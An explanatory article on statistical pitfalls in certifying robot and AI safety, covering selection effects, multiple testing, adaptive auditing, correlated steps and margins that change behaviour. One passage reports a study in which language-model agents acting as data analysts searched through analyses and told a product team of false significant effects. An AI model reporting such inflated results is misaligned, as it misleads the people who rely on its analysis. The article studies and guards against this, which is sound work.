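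A robot's planner may generate a thousand candidate routes and keep the one that scores best. Suppose its forecasts are right for 950 routes, and the other 50 look like safe shortcuts only because of a forecast error. If the planner ranks shorter routes higher, it will nearly always pick one of those 50. The error rate is then 5% for a random candidate but close to 100% for the chosen one.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that parks simulated cars and tractor-trailers using camera images. A learned model predicts the vehicle's path, and 1,000 calibration runs set the width of a safety margin around it, with a permitted error of 5%. Each calibration run has one recorded sequence of actions, but in use the planner examines 960 to 3,840 candidates per plan, in six or seven rounds of 160 to 640. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee is "not simultaneous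 over all candidates examined by the planner". It covers the plan the planner keeps only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is doubtful because the planner selected it from many candidates.

The finished planner had no violations in 288 trials, 96 in each of three settings. If those trials are typical of real use, the rule of three puts the failure rate in each setting below about 3.1% with 95% confidence. That is better than the theorem's 5%, and it doesn't depend on how many candidates the planner examined, because the trials measure failures of the plans the vehicle carried out. The warehouse engineers could likewise freeze their planner and its margin, then test them together on fresh runs. To see whether selection is doing harm, they can compare forecast errors on the chosen routes with those on randomly picked candidates.

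Choosing between forecasting methods carries the same risk. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei et al., 2025) points out that picking the smallest of several valid conformal regions can invalidate the coverage guarantee. If ten methods each produce circles that fail in 5% of runs, the smallest circle could fail in up to 50% of runs. This worst case occurs when the methods fail in different runs and the failing circle is always the smallest. Hegazy and colleagues restore the guarantee by making the choice stable, so that it depends only weakly on the data. The engineers could also choose a method using pilot runs and then calibrate it on new ones.

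Leaving out failures is selection too, as with the dropped agents in the certificate for cooperative teams. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) shows that calibration and new runs stay exchangeable if the same rule selects from both and treats them alike. The engineers may restrict a certificate to runs with at most five people on the floor if they also calibrate it on such runs. They can't leave out robots for failing, because nobody can apply that rule to a run that hasn't happened yet. A buyer should ask why a certificate covers fewer robots than the engineers tested.

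### Learn then Test

Sometimes the engineers want to choose a setting after seeing how all the settings performed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a way to do this safely:

1. List the candidate settings, such as the distances at which a robot could start to brake.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its risk is above the limit, and calculate a p-value.
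3. Certify settings with any method that controls the FWER.
4. Use any certified setting, chosen for any reason.

As with Xu and Lu's list of certified policies, the choice needs no further test, even if the engineers reuse the same data to find the fastest setting.

Bonferroni's correction would work in the third step, but *fixed-sequence testing* often certifies more settings. The engineers put the settings in order before they look at the calibration data, usually with the most cautious first. They test each one at the full level of 0.05 and stop at the first that fails. They can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 0.05. This bound holds for any number of settings and any dependence between the tests.

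The table shows invented results for six braking distances, with 5,000 runs each and a permitted violation probability of 0.001.

| Braking distance | Violations | p-value | Bonferroni (0.0083) | Fixed sequence (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 0 | 0.007 | Pass | Pass |
| 90 cm | 1 | 0.040 | Fail | Pass |
| 80 cm | 0 | 0.007 | Pass | Pass |
| 70 cm | 1 | 0.040 | Fail | Pass |
| 60 cm | 2 | 0.125 | Fail | Fail |
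| 50 cm | 1 | 0.040 | Fail | Not tested |

Fixed-sequence testing lets the robots use 70 centimetres instead of 80. The 50-centimetre setting gets no certificate, although its p-value is below 0.05, because the procedure stopped before reaching it. If the 100-centimetre setting had failed by bad luck, the engineers would have certified nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the order when it isn't clear where the safe settings are. With two starting points, each would get a level of 0.025.

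*Available Guardrails* (2026) combines this method with Bonferroni's. It divides the cases that a system handles into J units and runs a fixed sequence of tests in each unit at level δ/J, where δ is the total error level. It chooses the division using separate planning data. It uses one part of those data to create eight candidate divisions and another part to pick the best, because the estimates used to create a candidate will make it look better than it is. A poor choice reduces the number of certificates but can't make them invalid, since the final tests use independent data.

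### Retrying until something passes

When engineers adjust a software version that failed its test and try again, each new version needs its own share of the error budget, and the shares assigned to failed versions can't be reused. Trying a new analysis on the same data is harder to detect because the runs and the software are unchanged.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such searching on language models working as data analysts. The experiments used real records, such as those of online customers, and assigned an imaginary treatment at random, so there was no effect to find. Over ten rounds, each model could change which facts about the customers' past it adjusted for, and saw the estimated effect and p-value each time. It then told a product team whether the effect was significant. Eleven models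 each analysed 240 experiments.

When the models searched through analyses of the complete data, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, instead of the intended 5%. Ten independent tests would have given a rate of 40%, but the rate was lower because ten analyses of the same data mostly agree. He and colleagues then divided the data into batches and made the models choose the analysis of each batch before seeing its results, so those results could influence only the analysis of later batches. The false positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

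Pooled over all the models, the rate was 11.1% with searching and 6.8% with the analysis fixed first. The models' first analyses, which involved no search, had a rate of 7.5%, so searching doesn't explain why 6.8% is still above 5%. Part of the reason may be that the confidence intervals are exact only for large samples. He and colleagues also reran the second experiment's analyses on the complete data and reported the most significant one each time. The rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The models had proposed the same analyses as before, so the protection came from fixing the analysis first.

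This rule, which He and colleagues call "Lock Before Reveal", doesn't require setting data aside for the search, as the usual safe alternative does. In experiments with a real effect, setting data aside made the confidence intervals wider than if the models had made no adjustments. The intervals under the new rule were 17% to 19% narrower than those with data set aside.

Researchers often preregister an analysis, which means publishing the plan in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this works only if the data don't exist yet. Anyone can query a released language model at any time, so a researcher could try out an analysis first and register it afterwards. The remedy in the title is to register the analysis before the next model comes out. A simulator is just as easy to query in advance, so the warehouse engineers could hand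 over their plan and then let an outsider choose the random seeds, which determine the chance events in each run. An outsider can also compare the number of analyses in the computer logs with the number in the report.

### Auditors who choose their cases as they go

Searching for weaknesses is a good way to test a system, but the results are hard to interpret. An auditor who keeps returning to the cases that a system finds difficult can't use the failure rate as an estimate of its average. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) replace the average with two opposing null hypotheses:

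- The system has no weak spot. Every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases has a success rate of at least q.
- The auditor will find a weak spot. Within a budget of m cases, the auditor will settle on groups with a success rate below q.

Rejecting the first hypothesis shows that the system has a weak spot, and rejecting the second means that it has passed this audit. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the tests need no correction for each other. Each test uses an e-process and stops when it reaches 20, which gives an error level of 0.05.

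Suppose q is 0.83 and the auditor suspects that the success rate in some group is only 0.6. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.17, or 2.35, and a success multiplies it by 0.6/0.83, or 0.72. Four failures in a row are enough to show a weak spot. If the system has no weak spot, every group has a success rate of at least 0.83, so the expected factor is at most 1 whichever group the auditor picks next. The auditor can therefore choose each group on a hunch and stop at any time.

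Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can pass a system with probability greater than the test's error level, because the auditor could still find a weak spot. The second test therefore starts at case m. If its alternative is a success rate of 0.93, it then needs 27 successes in a row to pass the system.

In 100 repetitions of each simulated audit, an auditor who knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 cases to demonstrate it. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weak spot. Those passes were not statistical errors, because the claim concerns one auditor's strategy, which did miss the weak spot. To show that the whole system is sound, a pass must come from an auditor who would eventually find any weak spot, so an engineer relying on an audit needs evidence that the auditor can find faults.

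### Counting steps as if they were runs

Suppose the engineers want to show that robot 3's average violation probability per step is below 0.001. They record 15 clean runs of 200 steps and count 3,000 clean trials, just over the 2,995 they need. But when a run is easy for robot 3, most of the 200 steps are easy, so the 3,000 steps are not independent trials.

The *design effect* measures how much information this costs. It is the variance of an estimate from grouped data divided by the variance from the same number of independent trials, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For runs of T steps, with correlation r between any two steps of the same run, it is

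1 + (T − 1)r.

With 200 steps per run and a correlation of 0.1 between steps, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. Each run is therefore equivalent to 200/20.9, or about 9.6, independent steps. The 15 runs together are equivalent to about 144 independent steps, so the upper bound on the violation probability is about 2.1% instead of 0.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this is an approximation and that the beta-binomial model is better for an exact bound. Under that model, a robot exactly at the limit would complete 15 clean runs 65% of the time, not 5% as the engineers think. Getting that figure down to 5% takes about 105 clean runs. The design effect gives 313, which is too pessimistic here, but both numbers are far above 15.

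The engineers can detect correlation between steps by counting the violations in each run and comparing the counts. If a robot averages ten violations in 200 steps, independent steps would give a variance of 9.5 between runs. A variance of about 200 would mean a design effect of about 21. If there are no violations, they can't estimate the correlation this way, and the safest option is to treat each run as one trial. NIST, the US standards agency, describes mixed models for larger evaluations with some failures. These models estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each source.

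Language-model tests have the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, which is what matters to users because they receive individual responses. Kaur also argues that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the last, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. The e-processes that Zhou and colleagues use can count each case separately only because their null hypothesis limits the chance of failure in every case, regardless of the outcomes of earlier cases.

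### When the robots react to the margin

Engineers need recordings of the robots to calibrate a safety margin. Once they add the margin, each robot takes wider turns, the people and other robots around it respond, and the recordings no longer match what happens on the floor.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated this with two and three vehicles that forecast and avoid each other. They first recorded runs without a margin. One method calibrated the margin once, from 1,000 runs. Another used four rounds of 250 runs, each with the latest margin in place, and recalibrated after each round. A third also retrained the forecasting software in each round. Only one vehicle used the margin in the two-vehicle simulations, while all three used it in the three-vehicle simulations. In the table, a miss is a forecast whose region didn't contain the vehicle's true position,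 and a success is a run in which the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

| | Calibrated once | Recalibrated in rounds | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles: successes | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles: successes | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

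The margin calibrated only once was far too small for three vehicles and too large for two, which sometimes blocked each other. The engineers therefore can't assume that an outdated margin is at least large enough. They can check by measuring the miss rate after the robots start using the margin.

The figures may make all three methods look better than they are. Binny and Dixit calibrated each margin to hold at every moment of a run, but the table reports the share of individual forecasts that missed. A single miss makes the whole run a failure under their guarantee, so the share of failed runs is normally at least as high as the share of missed forecasts, and it could be much higher. Even a 7.1% miss rate therefore doesn't establish that the 10% target was met.

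Recalibrating in rounds works if the changes to the margin shrink towards zero. Suppose widening the margin by 10 centimetres changes the robots' behaviour enough to move the next calibrated margin by 5 centimetres. The next round moves it by 2.5, and the margin eventually settles. If a change of 10 centimetres led to a change of 12, the margin would never settle. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges when the ratio of each change to the one before is below 1. In the three-vehicle simulation without retraining, the margin started to move again when they continued past four rounds, so the result depended on when they stopped.

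Their guarantee applies only once the margin has settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give one for every round. They start with a margin that is certainly wide enough, calibrate a new one from runs with the old one in place, and then widen it to allow for how much the others could react to the change. If the current margin is r, the newly calibrated one is q, and q is no larger than r, the next margin is

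(q + κr)/(1 + κ),

where κ limits how much the required margin can change for each metre of change in the margin. In a simulation with six small drones, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.82 metres. After five rounds it was about 1 metre.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this method kept the pedestrian within the margin in at least the intended 90% of runs. With a margin calibrated only once, coverage fell almost to zero. Recalibrating without the extra allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds. The drones were safe with every method, probably because they had all learned to avoid each other in training and hardly reacted to a new margin. The method needs a reliable value of κ, and the guarantee fails if people react more strongly than the engineers assumed.

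Multiple testing causes two problems here. Each round has its own 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set, so the engineers would have to divide the 5% among the rounds to cover them all. The drone study also calibrated a separate 90% margin for each of five neighbours and used the largest, which guarantees only 50% for all five together, whereas using one score per run would have guaranteed 90%.

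A certificate covers a system's behaviour only under the conditions that the engineers assessed. Kaur shows that a clean test record puts no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking the tests to real use, because failures could come from a situation that is very rare in the tests but very common afterwards. Where conditions change gradually, engineers can state such an assumption explicitly, as Trakas and colleagues do with their buffer for rising risk.

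### Testing the procedure on unsafe systems

The engineers can look for several of these mistakes at once by running their whole procedure on simulated systems they have deliberately made unsafe, so that any certificate is a false one. The trial has to include everything they would do in practice, such as searching for settings, dropping robots, repeating failed tests and stopping early.

If the true rate of false certificates is 5%, 1,000 repetitions measure it to within about 1.4 percentage points, so the engineers should see between 36 and 64 certificates. If they quietly allow one retest after a failure, a system at the limit will get about 98. Much smaller checks can miss errors of this size. For example, He and colleagues required at least 26 of 30 confidence intervals to contain the true effect on each of their ten tasks. A method whose intervals missed the true effect 15% of the time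 would pass on any one task about half the time, but would be unlikely to pass on all ten. They also ran a larger check with 2,000 new random assignments, in which 94.9% to 95.0% of the intervals contained the true effect.

A procedure can be safe in one unsafe system and fail in another, so the engineers should try several:

- Every robot is exactly at the permitted limit at every step.
- One agent-step is at the limit and all the others are nearly perfect, which is the worst case for a joint certificate.
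- Half the robots are unsafe, and their violations fall in the same runs.
- Half the robots are unsafe, and their violations fall in different runs.
- The robots change their routes when the margin changes.

For most of these, they can draw the violations directly from a probability model without simulating any movement, so repeating a 9,676-run test a thousand times takes little compute. Only the last case needs the full simulator. They should then repeat the exercise with safe systems to measure the procedure's power.

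These simulations check the statistics but not whether the tests can find a real fault. For that, Kaur recommends a positive control, a real system known to be unsafe. Engineers could tilt a robot's camera and see how often their test campaign detects the fault. Suppose a campaign reports a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the campaign instead reports failures in 85% of safe systems, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from a safe system, so the detection rate alone doesn't show how much a clean result means.

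### What the report must state

In a notice about its draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result has 22 entries. For a group of agents over many steps, a reader needs at least the following:

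- **The claim:** its exact wording, the safety property, the permitted risk, and the conditions under which the engineers tested it.
- **The unit:** whether one trial is a step, a run, a shift or a whole test campaign, with the number of trials and failures in that unit.
- **The number of tests:** all the agents, steps, properties, layouts and settings, including failed attempts and earlier versions.
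- **The error rate:** which one the engineers controlled, at what level, with which correction, and what they assumed about dependence.
- **The plan:** what they fixed before they saw the data, how often they looked at the results, and when they would stop.
- **Omissions:** every robot or run they left out, and the rule they used.
- **The result:** a confidence bound as well as the verdict.
- **Changes since the test:** any difference in software, margins or surroundings, and how the agents might react to it.
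- **The check:** how many certificates the procedure issued to unsafe systems and to safe ones, and out of how many repetitions.
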